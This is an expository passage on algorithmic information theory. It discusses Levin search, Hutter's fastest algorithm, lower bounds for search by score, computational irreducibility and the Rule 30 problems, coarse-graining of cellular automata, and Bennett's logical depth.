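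Levin search can still work when a very short solution exists. In 1996 Marco Wiering and Schmidhuber used it on mazes in which the agent cannot see its full situation. According to their abstract, in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, it succeeded on mazes with many more states and obstacles than earlier authors had managed. They also tried an adaptive version that raises the probability of instructions found in earlier successful programs. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, from 2004, works through a sequence of tasks and reuses earlier solutions. Both changes shorten the effective length of the program sought, which halves the search time for each bit saved.

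For inference, $Kt$ improves on $K^t$ by also reflecting the time needed to find a program. But a string's $Kt$ can be low relative to its length even when finding the program is infeasible. The pseudorandom string has a $Kt$ of at most a few thousand, and even a search of $2^{1000}$ steps would take too long. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, conclude that a theory of efficient learning needs an account of time-bounded descriptions and, separately, of how hard they are to find.

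### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter moved the exponential factor to a place where it does less harm. The starting point is any program or formal specification $p^*$ of the function to compute. Hutter's algorithm $M$ splits the computer's time between three processes:

- One process, with 10% of the time, goes through all proofs in a formal system and collects those showing that some program $p$ computes the same function as $p^*$ within a time bound $t_p$.
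- Another, also with 10%, works out the value of each bound for the input at hand.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest bound so far, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting afresh each time.

For every program $p$ with such a proof, the total time satisfies

$$\mathrm{time}_M(x) \le 5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to compute the bound itself. The 5 comes from the restarts. In the worst case the repeated runs add up to four times $t_p(x)$, and four divided by 80% is five.

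The factor $2^{|p|}$ remains in $d_p$, but it multiplies only the time for computing the bound, which is usually tiny. The constant $c_p$ is exponential in the length of the *proof*, so a 1,000-bit proof already makes it larger than $2^{1000}$. Hutter's algorithm can keep its list of proofs for later inputs, so it needs to spend these $c_p$ steps only once, but no physical computer could run that long.

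Unlike Levin search, $M$ does not need answers that are quick to check. For example, it can decide whether a 3-SAT instance has a solution, even though a "no" has no short certificate. However, it ignores programs that are correct but have no proof of correctness. A restriction like this is unavoidable, because Manuel Blum showed that certain problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and longer ones. The formal system cannot prove that $M$ itself is correct, because that would prove the system's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

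As a corollary, wrapping $M$ around the shortest program that provably computes the function gives a program that obeys the time bound above and is only a constant longer, because the wrapper has a fixed length. Shortness and speed therefore do not conflict asymptotically for a function with infinitely many inputs. They still conflict for a single string like $s$, because $c_p$ alone is far larger than $2^{40}$.

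### A lower bound for search by score

Levin's theorem gives an upper bound on the time a search needs. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, proves a lower bound for methods whose only information about a candidate program is a score, such as the number of target symbols it reproduces. These methods include Levin search and evolutionary algorithms.

In Silva's model a candidate is a fixed skeleton with fields to fill in, each with $d$ possible values. The search starts from a poor baseline. A set of fields is *coupled* if changing only some of them never affects the score, while some change to all of them at once improves it. The size $\kappa$ of the largest coupled set is the *coupling width*. It works like the number of dials on a combination lock that gives no click until every dial is right. If $m$ settings of the coupled fields improve the score, then in the worst case any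 such method must score on the order of

$$\frac{(d-1)^\kappa}{m}$$

candidates. The proof uses an adversary who places the improving settings where the search looks last. It needs no unproved assumptions, and it holds for randomised searches as well.

One can lower the coupling width by reformulating the problem, but the reformulation itself takes bits to describe. Silva's "conservation law" says that for a target $x$ of length $n$,

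$$K(r) + \log_2 S \;\ge\; \frac{\log_2(d-1)}{\log_2 d}\,K(x) - O(\log n),$$

where $r$ is the reformulation and $S$ is the number of candidates that the search must still score in the worst case. With 54 possible operations per field the fraction is 0.995. For a target with a complexity of 1,000 bits, a reformulation of 300 bits would leave at least about $2^{695}$ candidates, apart from the logarithmic term. Without any reformulation, the bound comes close to the factor $2^{|p|}$ in Levin's theorem.

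The law needs much stronger assumptions than the first theorem. The score must record only whether a candidate reproduces the whole target. The target must have a single generating program, and describing that program must take as many bits as picking one candidate from the whole search space. The skeleton must have a short description, and the reformulation must preserve the score, the coupling and the single solution. These conditions are close to a needle-in-a-haystack search for one incompressible solution, where it is not very surprising that only information about the solution's position helps. Silva leaves open what happens when a reformulation creates several solutions.

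The restriction to scores matters even more. One of Silva's examples hides a binary number in $k$ fields so that every wrong setting scores zero. For $k = 100$, a search by score needs about $2^{99}$ attempts on average, but someone who looks at the first term of the output can work out the number with a few arithmetic operations per digit. The theorem therefore does not apply to a learner that reads its data. Even so, if one-way functions exist, every polynomial-time method misses almost all of some family of targets, although each target has a short and fast program.

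Silva also built a search engine, OMNIS, and gave it ten minutes for each of 3,914 sequences. These were integer sequences, mostly from an online encyclopedia, and outputs of cellular automata (rows of cells that update by a fixed local rule). A program counted as a discovery if it was shorter than the observed terms and predicted a held-out block of at least 20 further terms. OMNIS succeeded on 2,383 sequences, or 61%. Many of the automata produce identical output, so there were only 2,095 distinct targets, of which OMNIS recovered 606, or 29%. As a check, Silva shuffled the terms of some sequences, and OMNIS accepted none of the 201 shuffled sequences that had high entropy.

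The most impressive discovery is a 74.5-bit program for the chaotic centre column of the Rule 30 automaton. The program correctly predicted all 125 held-out bits. Scoring $2^{74.5}$ candidates at a billion a second would take over 800,000 years, so the program shapes built into OMNIS's strategies evidently helped a great deal. Rule 30 was also one of the 14 targets Silva used to develop the engine.

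The experiments are a weak test of the law. An exponential barrier would predict a gap between the slowest discoveries and the failures at the ten-minute limit. Silva points to such a gap, but in one population it is only 13 seconds wide. Longer programs took longer to find overall, but within each of the four largest families of programs, length explained less than a fifth of the variation in time. Silva attributes the overall trend to the order in which the engine tries its strategies.

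## Predicting a system without simulating it, from 1985

Silva's search engine found a very short program, of 74.5 bits, for Rule 30's centre column. But every known way to compute the column's first million cells works through the automaton's rows one after another, which takes on the order of a trillion single-cell updates, or about $2^{40}$. If there is no quicker way, those million bits are a real example of the slow string $s$. In 1985 the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many simple systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that finding their state after $n$ steps takes about as much work as running them.

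### Elementary cellular automata

The simplest systems Wolfram studied are rows of cells, each white (0) or black (1), that all update at once. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so a rule is a list of eight next colours, one for each way, and there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. A rule's number is its list read as a binary number.

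| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single black cell, most of the 256 rules produce patterns that die out, repeat or nest. Rule 30 produces regular stripes down the left side of its pattern, but most of the rest looks like noise. Mathematical scientists had tended to assume that, with the right model and enough ingenuity, they could find a formula for a system's outcome. They have such a formula for two bodies orbiting each other, but not for three.

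### The shortcut for Rule 90

Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. This amounts to adding the neighbours modulo 2, so that $1+1=0$. Start with one black cell at position 0. The colour of the cell at position $x$ after $t$ steps is then the number of routes that lead there from the start in $t$ moves, each one cell to the left or right, counted modulo 2. A route that ends at $x$ makes $k = (t+x)/2$ moves to the right, so the colour is

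$$\binom{t}{k} \bmod 2,$$

or white if $t+x$ is odd.

Predicting a cell doesn't require computing the binomial coefficient. Édouard Lucas showed in the nineteenth century that the coefficient is odd exactly when $t$ has a 1 in every binary place where $k$ has a 1. For $t=5$ (101 in binary), $k=1$ (001) meets this condition and $k=2$ (010) does not. The coefficients are 5, which is odd, and 10, which is even, so the first cell is black and the second white.

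The test compares about $\log_2 t$ pairs of digits. For $t = 2^{40}$, which has a single 1 in binary, only $k=0$ and $k=2^{40}$ pass, so the row is white except for its two end cells. Simulating the automaton that far would take around $2^{80}$ updates. The shortcut also works for starting rows with several black cells, because the patterns that grow from them add modulo 2.

Rule 150, which adds all three cells, has a similar shortcut. Wolfram, in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), gives the formula for the column next to the centre: the cell at step $n$ is black if $n$ ends in an odd number of binary zeros. In the same arithmetic, with $p$, $q$ and $r$ for the left, centre and right cells, Rule 30 is

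$$p + q + r + qr \bmod 2.$$

This rule differs from Rule 150 only by the product $qr$. Because of that term, patterns from different cells no longer just add up, and no comparable shortcut is known.

A complicated appearance is poor evidence that no shortcut exists. The powers of 3, written one below the other in base 6, follow a cellular automaton rule and look about as disorderly as the patterns of many other cellular automata. But repeated squaring computes $3^n$ with about $\log n$ multiplications instead of $n$.

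### The Rule 30 prizes

In October 2019 Wolfram offered 30,000 dollars in prizes for the answers to three questions about the column that runs down from Rule 30's single black cell:

1. Does the column always remain non-periodic?
2. Do black and white occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does finding the $n$th cell take at least on the order of $n$ steps?

Wolfram's team has computed a billion cells of the column, and they do not settle into a repeating pattern. Of these, 500,025,038 are black and 499,974,962 are white. A billion tosses of a fair coin would miss an even split by at least this much about one time in nine. Every possible block of 22 cells turns up within the first 59 million steps. Wolfram also tried statistical tests and neural networks, but found no regularity to exploit.

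None of this answers the questions, since a regular pattern could begin after a trillion steps. Wolfram found a four-colour rule whose centre column looks random for 251 steps and then stays the same colour for at least a million.

A "yes" to the third question would establish much less than irreducibility. Direct simulation takes on the order of $n^2$ updates, so a method that took $n^{1.5}$ steps would be a shortcut, and the answer could still be "yes". Wolfram knows of no method with an exponent below 2. A "no" to the first question implies a "no" to the third, because if the column eventually repeated with period $p$, the remainder of $n$ divided by $p$ would give the $n$th cell almost at once.

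Most of the progress has been on the first question. Rule 30 can also be computed sideways, because a cell's new colour and the old colours of that cell and its right neighbour determine the old colour of its left neighbour. Two adjacent columns therefore determine everything to their left. If both eventually repeated, every column further left would repeat with the same period from the same step on. But columns far enough to the left are still white at that step and turn black much later, which is a contradiction. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns, adjacent or not, can both become periodic.

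*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, September 2026) proves that no column in Rule 30 ever becomes permanently white or permanently black if the start has a finite, non-zero number of black cells. The proof has to use the "or" in Rule 30, because the statement is false for Rule 90, where starting with two black cells on either side of a white one keeps the white cell white for ever. Whether a column can repeat with a period of two or more remains open.

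The diagonals parallel to the right edge all repeat, and *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems* (2026) proves that the period at most doubles from one diagonal to the next. But the centre cell of row $t$ lies on the $t$th diagonal, where the period may be far longer than $t$, so knowing that the diagonal repeats does not help predict the cell.

A small machine that reads the binary digits of $n$ once, from the lowest up, can compute the Rule 150 column. For Rule 30's centre column, *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) derives from the first 131,072 cells that any such machine would need at least 8,191 internal states. This bound does not rule out larger machines or other methods.

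All three prize problems were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the website of an independent project on the first problem. Nobody appears to have announced a solution by early December.

### A formal definition

The idea that one can reach $E_n$, the state after $n$ steps, only by passing through all the earlier states is too strict if taken literally. A program could compute every row with black and white swapped, and swap them back only in the last row. It would never produce the earlier rows themselves, but it would save no work. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives a definition that allows for such detours.

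- An *enumerating machine* is a Turing machine that, given $n$, writes down $E_1, E_2, \dots, E_n$ in order.
- It is *efficient* if no other enumerating machine is faster by more than a constant factor. Let $T(n)$ be its running time. For Rule 30, $T(n)$ is of order $n^2$ on a machine with two tapes.
- An *approximation* of an enumerating machine writes down data $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$ in order, and one fixed program turns each $r_i$ into $E_i$. This conversion must take much less time than $T(n)/n$, the average time that the simulation spends on a step.
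- The system is irreducible if every machine that computes $E_n$ for all $n$ is such an approximation.

It follows that no machine can beat the efficient simulation by more than a constant factor. By definition, any machine that computes $E_n$ produces the data $r_i$ along the way, so inserting the conversion program after each $r_i$ gives a machine that writes down every $E_i$. The $n$ conversions together take much less time than $T(n)$, so this enumerating machine is about as fast as the original. No enumerating machine is substantially faster than the efficient one.

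The original definition excluded every automaton with steadily growing rows. It required the conversion to take much less than $T(n)/n$, which is about $n$ for Rule 30, but a row of Rule 30 has $2n+1$ cells, so writing it already takes about $n$ steps. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, allows the conversion to take time of the same order as $T(n)/n$. The revision also distinguishes *strongly* irreducible systems, in which the condition holds for every $n$, from those in which it holds only for infinitely many $n$. A system that does something irreducible at odd steps and prints 1 at even steps belongs to the weaker class.

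The definition applies to programs that work for all $n$, because a program for a single $n$ can contain the answer. A proof that Rule 30 is irreducible would therefore not show that its first million cells are slow to compute from a short program.

Zwirn and Delahaye had first tried to define irreducibility by the Kolmogorov complexity or logical depth of a system's states (a state's depth is roughly the running time of its shortest program). That fails for a system whose state is a single bit, since one bit is never complex or deep. Rule 30's rows are not complex either, because the rule and the number $n$ completely describe row $n$, so the row's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about $\log n$ plus a constant.

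Being unable to skip the earlier states is a stronger condition than being unable to save time. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute the $n$th binary digit of pi without computing the earlier ones, but it still takes at least on the order of $n$ steps. It is easy to misjudge whether something meets the stronger condition. Zwirn and Delahaye listed $2^n$, written in decimal, as a likely example of irreducibility, but Zwirn noted in a revision that a machine can compute $3^n$ without passing through all the smaller powers, and the same method works for $2^n$. Nobody has proved that any of the other candidates, such as Rule 30 or the $n$th prime number, is irreducible.

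### Undecidable, universal, P-complete or slow

Writers on complex systems often equate irreducibility with one of three other properties. These are easier to prove, but none of them implies irreducibility.

*Undecidability* concerns what a system will ever do, with no limit on the number of steps. In the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton that John Conway invented in 1970, no general method can tell whether a starting pattern will eventually die out. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) uses this example to illustrate unpredictable behaviour. But the state after any given number of steps is computable, and undecidability alone does not make it slow to compute. For example, a system might test at step $n$ whether the $n$th list of whole numbers solves a given equation. Any step can be computed without running the earlier ones, because the $n$th list is quick to find and test. Yet no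 general method can tell, for every such equation, whether a solution will ever turn up.

A system is *universal* if it can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, which makes some questions about its long-run behaviour undecidable. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, shows that three trivial rules, alternating from cell to cell, can reproduce Rule 110. But universality only guarantees that suitable starting rows exist. From a single black cell, Rule 110 behaves in a complicated way for a few thousand steps and then settles into repetition, so there is a shortcut for predicting it from that start. Zwirn and Delahaye should not have listed Rule 110 among their candidates, because they use a single black cell throughout.

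*P-completeness* mainly concerns speed on parallel computers. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting Rule 110 for $t$ steps from an arbitrary starting row is P-complete. If many processors working together could do this in time polynomial in $\log t$, they could speed up every problem in P in the same way, which most researchers think impossible. P-completeness does not rule out a method that takes $t^{1.5}$ steps on an ordinary computer instead of $t^2$.

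Proving irreducibility requires a lower bound on the time to reach step $n$. Such bounds are rare, and for most explicit problems researchers can prove little beyond the time a program needs to read its input, which is about $\log n$ steps for a number $n$.

The *time hierarchy theorem* is one of the few tools that give strong lower bounds without unproved assumptions. It shows that a computer can solve more problems when given somewhat more time. For example, some problems can be solved in about $n^2 \log^2 n$ steps but not in the order of $n^2$. The proof constructs a problem whose input is the text of a program. The task is to run that program on its own text for about $n^2$ steps and give the opposite answer. A program that solved this within $n^2$ steps would have to contradict itself when given its own text. The extra factor of $\log^2 n$ allows for the overhead of simulating the program.

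The theorem constructs problems that have no shortcuts, but Rule 30 need not be one of them. Applying the bound to a particular system requires encoding arbitrary programs in it, which is possible for a universal Turing machine. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that nobody can speed up such a machine by much more than a factor of $\log^2 n$, because every program it runs would speed up too.

The argument also works in part for Rule 110. Neary and Woods's encoding slows a program down only polynomially, so a method that found the state after $t$ steps from every start, in time polynomial in $\log t$ and the size of the starting description, would contradict the hierarchy theorem. Rule 110 therefore has no general shortcut as good as Rule 90's. This argument depends on being free to choose the starting row. When the start is always a single black cell, only $n$ varies, and nobody knows how to encode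 a hard problem in $n$ alone.

| Claim | Rule 90 | Rule 110 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some long-run questions are undecidable | no | yes | unknown |
| It is universal | no | yes | unknown |
| Prediction from any start is P-complete | almost certainly not | yes | unknown |
| No shortcut polynomial in $\log t$ covers every start | no | yes | unknown |
| No such shortcut exists for a single black cell | no | no | unknown |

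### Prediction at a larger scale

The main objection to Wolfram's pessimism is that people seldom need the exact state of every cell. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether automata can be predicted in a similar way.

Their method cuts the row into blocks of $N$ cells and replaces each block by a single coarse cell, according to some fixed map $\pi$. It then looks for a coarse rule $B$ that keeps in step with the original rule $A$:

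$$\pi(A^N a) = B(\pi(a)) \quad \text{for every starting row } a.$$

Running the original for $N$ steps and then blurring the result must give exactly the same row as blurring first and running $B$ once. If it does, anyone who wants only the blurred picture can run $B$ instead.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found such a map for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including some that look random and Rule 110, which is universal. The other 16 are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they would have found maps for these too with more computing power, and argue that almost every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale.

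The method is most useful for Rule 184, a model of one-lane traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Each coarse cell represents a block of two cells and records whether that stretch of road is empty, half full or full. A three-colour rule for the coarse cells predicts exactly how traffic jams develop, omitting only the positions of individual cars within a block.

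Other successes are much weaker than you would expect from the count of 240. Rule 146 looks random, but grouping its cells into blocks of three turns it into the very simple Rule 128. A block, or coarse cell, is black only if all three of its cells are black, and it stays black only if both its coarse neighbours are black too. From a random start, a coarse cell is black with probability 1/8 at first, 1/512 after three steps and 1/32,768 after six. The prediction is exact, but it soon gives little information because nearly every coarse cell is white.

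The reduction of Rule 110 to Rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step, is even less informative. A coarse cell is black only where a five-cell pattern occurs that Rule 110 can never produce, so the coarse rule predicts only that this pattern will not appear. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found coarse versions of Rule 110 that leave out only redundant detail. With blocks of 12 cells, these drop 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks but remain as complicated as the original.

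Zwirn replied in 2013 that coarse-graining leaves out the small-scale details, whereas irreducibility is about the exact state. This is correct, and the two results are compatible. Israeli and Goldenfeld use "irreducible" to mean undecidable, for want of a better definition, so they do not show that anyone can compute an exact state faster. They dispute the inference that a system must be unpredictable if its exact state is.

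Another objection is that irreducibility depends on how a problem is represented. Zwirn reports that Reisinger and colleagues took a game with reducible rules and rewrote it in an equivalent form that appears irreducible. But if translating between the two forms is quick, a shortcut for one is also a shortcut for the other. The example shows that people can miss a shortcut, which is a good reason to be cautious about calling Rule 30 irreducible.

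### Forecasting real systems

Irreducibility and chaos limit prediction in different ways. In a chaotic system, small errors in the measured starting state grow until the forecast is useless. An irreducible system would be hard to forecast even with perfect measurements and a perfect model, because of the computation required. Forecasts in advance would still be possible, since a computer can simulate many processes faster than they happen, but looking further ahead would always take correspondingly more computation.

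Nobody has proved that any physical system is irreducible, and a failed forecast is not evidence of irreducibility. A proof would apply only to the quantity it was about. A traffic planner who cannot predict where a particular car will be may still predict the jam. For each quantity, we have to check whether a coarse description works, and also whether it predicts anything of interest, as Rule 146 shows. Forecasters also have more freedom than Israeli and Goldenfeld allowed themselves, because an approximate coarse rule is often good enough.

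Uncertainty about the starting row can make the best forecast trivial. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives a short proof that if fair coin flips decide the starting row, every later cell of Rule 30 is black with probability exactly one half. This is because a cell's new colour is its left neighbour's colour, possibly reversed, and the left neighbour is equally likely to be black or white. The proof does not apply when the automaton starts from a single black cell, because that start is certain. Someone who knows nothing about a random starting row can give the correct odds for the billionth cell immediately, but finding its actual colour from a known row requires, as far as anyone knows, running the automaton.

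## Bennett's logical depth, from 1988

If Rule 30 has no shortcut, finding its millionth row requires a long computation. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, asked how one could tell from a finished object alone that a long computation, or a long history, lies behind it.

Kolmogorov complexity does not measure how organised an object is. A crystal has a very low $K$, because a short program can list the positions of its atoms. A gas has a very high $K$, because every molecule needs its own entry. Yet both seem trivial, unlike the human body and the digits of pi, which Bennett wrote in 1988 contain "internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history". Pi has a $K$ about as low as the crystal's, while the body's lies somewhere between the crystal's and the gas's. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett argues that the $K$ of a genome mostly reflects accidents. Proteins that do the same job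 can differ by several per cent, so evolution could have produced many other sequences, and $K$ counts the bits that record which one it did produce. Free energy is no better as a measure of organisation, since a vat of nitroglycerine has more of it than a person.

According to Semenov and colleagues, Gregory Chaitin first published Bennett's alternative in 1977, crediting an unpublished manuscript. A string is *logically deep* if slow programs contribute almost all of its weight under the universal prior. Bennett published his own full account, *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity*, in 1988.

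### From the shortest program to the significance level

The simplest definition of depth would be the running time of the shortest program. Bennett considered this and rejected it, because a one-bit difference in program length can change the depth enormously. If the program for the slow series is one bit shorter than the one for Machin's formula, the first million bits of pi are absurdly deep. On another universal machine, the program for Machin's formula might be the shorter one, and the depth would fall to perhaps $2^{40}$ steps.

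Bennett's remedy was to admit programs that are slightly longer than the shortest:

$$\mathrm{depth}_b(x) = \min\{\,t(p) : U(p) = x,\ |p| \le K(x) + b\,\}.$$

The number $b$ is the *significance level*. When $b$ is a few hundred bits, Machin's program counts on either machine. The level works like the one in a statistical test. A program $b$ bits longer than the shortest has $2^{-b}$ of its weight under the universal prior. If every program within 20 bits of the shortest is slow, any fast program is about a million times less likely than the shortest to have produced the string.

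Many programs that are each unlikely can still together make a string's origin likely. Suppose a quick process flips a million coins and produces the slow string $s$ once in $2^{110}$ runs. Each sequence of flips that leads to $s$ is in effect a program for $s$, about a million bits long. The formula above excludes all of these programs, but their combined weight is $2^{-110}$, about a thousandth of the weight of the 100-bit program. Bennett thought it possible, though unproved, that some strings have a high probability of arising fast even though no single program for them is both short and fast. The time-limited coding theorem would rule out extreme cases, but researchers can so far derive it only from strong assumptions.

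The final definition therefore depends on whether the program itself is compressible. A program $p$ counts at level $b$ if $|p| \le K(p) + b$. The program that prints $s$ verbatim is a million bits long but compresses to little more than 100 bits, because $s$ does, so as an explanation it contains about 999,900 bits of unnecessary assumptions. A program that consists mostly of real coin flips does not compress, so it counts regardless of its length.

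One can say almost the same thing in terms of probability. Let $P_t(x)$ be the total weight of the programs that print $x$ within $t$ steps. Then $x$ is $t$-deep with $b$ bits of confidence if

$$\frac{P_t(x)}{P(x)} < 2^{-b}.$$

The hypothesis that $x$ arose in $t$ steps or fewer is then less probable than $b$ tails in a row.

Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2017), in *On the rate of decrease in logical depth*, give a short proof that the two versions agree up to a shift in $b$ of roughly $\log b$. If every fast program for $x$ compresses by $b$ bits, the compressed versions also lead to $x$ and have at least $2^b$ times the weight, so the fast programs have at most a fraction $2^{-b}$ of the total weight. Conversely, if the fast programs have less than a fraction $2^{-b}$ of the weight, the weight of each can be multiplied by $2^b$ without exceeding the total for $x$. By the argument behind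 the coding theorem, a larger weight means a shorter codeword, so each fast program has a description about $b$ bits shorter than itself.

Bennett's definition of depth uses Solomonoff's prior unchanged. Levin's $Kt$ ranks slow programs lower, but Bennett accepted a short, slow program as a string's most likely origin and measured depth by how long that program runs.

### The depth of five strings

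Suppose $K(s)$ is exactly 100 and no quick random process of the kind just described produces $s$. The depth of $s$ is then $2^{40}$ steps at every significance level up to about 999,900 bits. From that level on, the verbatim program qualifies, and the depth drops to $2^{20}$ steps.

Bennett advised using strings longer than the program that makes one simple machine imitate another, so that depth is reasonably robust. Such a program is typically a few thousand bits long, so a significance level of 5,000 bits leaves room for it.

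| String | K | Depth at 5,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | tens of bits | about $2^{20}$ |
| A million coin flips | about a million bits | about $2^{20}$ |
| Pseudorandom bits from a 128-bit seed | at most a few thousand bits | at most the generator's running time, perhaps $2^{30}$ |
| The first million bits of pi | a few hundred bits | at most $2^{40}$, probably far less |
| The slow string $s$ | 100 bits | $2^{40}$ |

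A string of a million zeros has very low $K$ and a string of a million coin flips has very high $K$, but both have the same depth, which is the time it takes to write a million bits. Bennett wanted this result for a crystal, which is ordered like the zeros, and a gas, which is random like the coin flips.

Pi is a weaker example than the 1988 wording suggests. Methods known since the 1970s compute its first $n$ bits in about $n$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, so a program of modest length is also fast. *Complexity in the Universe* uses the *second* million digits of pi as its example. The obvious program has to compute the first million digits and discard them, but with the 1970s methods this only roughly doubles the work. Bennett says only that this string may be deep and that nobody has proved it.

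The pseudorandom string is shallow because depth, like $K^t$, leaves out the time needed to find the best explanation.

### How much the number depends on the level and the machine

As the significance level $b$ rises, more programs count, so depth can only fall or stay the same. According to *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013), the depth of an $n$-bit string $x$ starts no lower than the running time of its fastest shortest program and falls to the order of $n \log n$ by the time $b$ reaches about $n - K(x)$.

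Depth can fall very abruptly as the significance level rises. Antunes and colleagues proved in 2017 that for some strings of length $n$, raising the significance level by one bit lowers the depth by more than any computable function of $n$. The shortest program for such a string runs for longer than any computable limit, while the program that contains the string verbatim needs only a computable number of steps. The significance level passes through at most about $n$ values between the two, so at least one of the one-bit increases accounts for at least about $1/n$ of the total fall, which is still more than any computable function.

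The instability of the first definition therefore remains after adding a significance level, but the whole curve of depth against significance level shows where it occurs. A single depth value is meaningful for a string like $s$, whose curve stays flat over almost a million levels, but not for a string whose curve drops near the chosen level.

No program computes depth, because $P(x)$ is uncomputable. However, running every program for $t$ steps gives $P_t(x)$ exactly, and finding a short, slow program for $x$ gives a lower bound on $P(x)$. A long enough search can therefore confirm that a deep string is deep, but no search can confirm in general that a string is shallow, since a short program for it may still be running. Bennett considered this a necessary feature of science, where at any time some phenomena look more random and less deep than they are.

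Depth also depends on the machine more than $K$ does. On the machine that idles for 399 steps after every real one, the depth of $s$ rises from $2^{40}$ to $400 \cdot 2^{40}$. A translator between two machines shifts the significance level by about its own length. In general, Bennett claims invariance only up to a polynomial in the running time, together with a constant and a term of order $\log b$ in the significance level. This leaves a wide margin for a single string, since squaring $2^{40}$ gives $2^{80}$. But the idle steps move the depth curve only a little, without the huge jump they caused in $K^t(s)$.

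The machine must also be simple. At a conference where Bennett presented the idea, the physicist Andreas Albrecht asked about a computer whose operating system prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H". Bennett replied that there is no problem if the operating system is part of the program, and that if it is part of the machine, nobody could fairly call the machine simple. But no theorem establishes which machines are simple.

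### Strings that are provably deep

Showing that $s$ is deep requires showing that no equally short program is faster, and for natural examples such lower bounds are out of reach. One can, however, construct a string for the purpose. Bennett gives a procedure that runs every program for up to $2^N$ steps and prints the first $N$-bit string whose weight from those programs is below $2^{-N/2}$. Such a string exists because the weights add up to at most 1, so no more than $2^{N/2}$ strings can have a weight of $2^{-N/2}$ or above. The procedure itself needs only about $\log N + c$ bits, where $c$ is the length of its fixed part. The string is therefore $2^N$-deep with about

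$$\frac{N}{2} - \log N - c$$

bits of confidence. For $N$ = one million that is 499,980 bits less $c$. No physical computer could carry out the procedure.

There are many such strings, but they are a small fraction of all strings. In *Computational Depth*, Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues prove that for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, at least $2^{\varepsilon n}$ strings of length $n$ have a gap between $K^{2^n}$ and $K$ of about $(1-\varepsilon)n$ bits. More than half of all $n$-bit strings have no program of $n-2$ bits or fewer that finishes within $2^n$ steps. The first $2^{\varepsilon n}$ of these in alphabetical order have the stated gap, because with unlimited time each can be recovered from its position in the list, which takes only $\varepsilon n$ bits. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this gives $2^{100}$ strings out of $2^{1000}$, each with a gap of about 900 bits less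 a logarithmic term.

It is less clear whether a computer or physical system with limited memory can reach such depths. A system with $N$ cells can pass through about $2^N$ states before repeating. But if every problem solvable with polynomial memory were also solvable in polynomial time, a faster program could predict each of those states. Bennett notes that strong pseudorandom generators, if they exist, would guarantee exponentially deep outputs.

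The best-known deep object is the infinite *halting sequence*, whose $n$th bit is 1 if the $n$th program, in order of length, eventually stops. The first $N$ bits have a very short description, the number of ones among them, which takes about $\log N$ bits. Given that number, one can recover the bits by running the first $N$ programs until that many have stopped, since the rest never will.

Any computable time limit $t$ makes the shortest description of the halting sequence's first $N$ bits far longer. The first string of $L$ bits that no program shorter than $L$ prints within a given computable limit has a tiny program but a large $K^t$. For each position $i$ in that string, there is a short program that computes the string, halts if the $i$th bit is 1, and otherwise loops forever. Because these $L$ programs are short, they all appear early in the numbering, and the halting sequence contains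 the whole string at their positions. A fast description of the sequence's first $N$ bits would therefore give a fast description of the string. So $K^t$ of the first $N$ bits is at least about $N$ divided by a power of $\log N$, while $K$ is only about $\log N$.

A sequence $X$ is *strongly deep* if, for every computable time limit $t$, the difference $K^t - K$ for its first $n$ bits grows without bound as $n$ does. Bennett proved that the halting sequence is strongly deep and that no computable or random sequence is. The full expansion of pi is shallow because it is computable. Chaitin's number $\Omega$, the probability that a program with randomly chosen bits halts, is shallow because it is random. The first $n$ bits of $\Omega$ determine which programs of up to $n$ bits halt, but they are incompressible, and extracting this information from them takes longer than any computable time limit.

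Bennett took the depth of the halting sequence as evidence of its usefulness, since anyone who could consult it could quickly answer a huge range of other questions. *Feasible Depth*, by Doty and Moser, reports that David Juedes, James Lathrop and Jack Lutz later formalized this idea. They proved that a sequence is strongly deep if consulting it makes a non-negligible share of all computable yes-or-no problems solvable within one fixed computable time limit.

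Which sequences count as deep also depends on how large the gap between $K^t$ and $K$ must be. Moser and Stephan show that if the required gap is large enough, the deep sequences are exactly the "high" ones. A sequence is high if a machine with access to it can compute a function that eventually exceeds every computable function. With a smaller required gap, some sequences that are not high are also deep.

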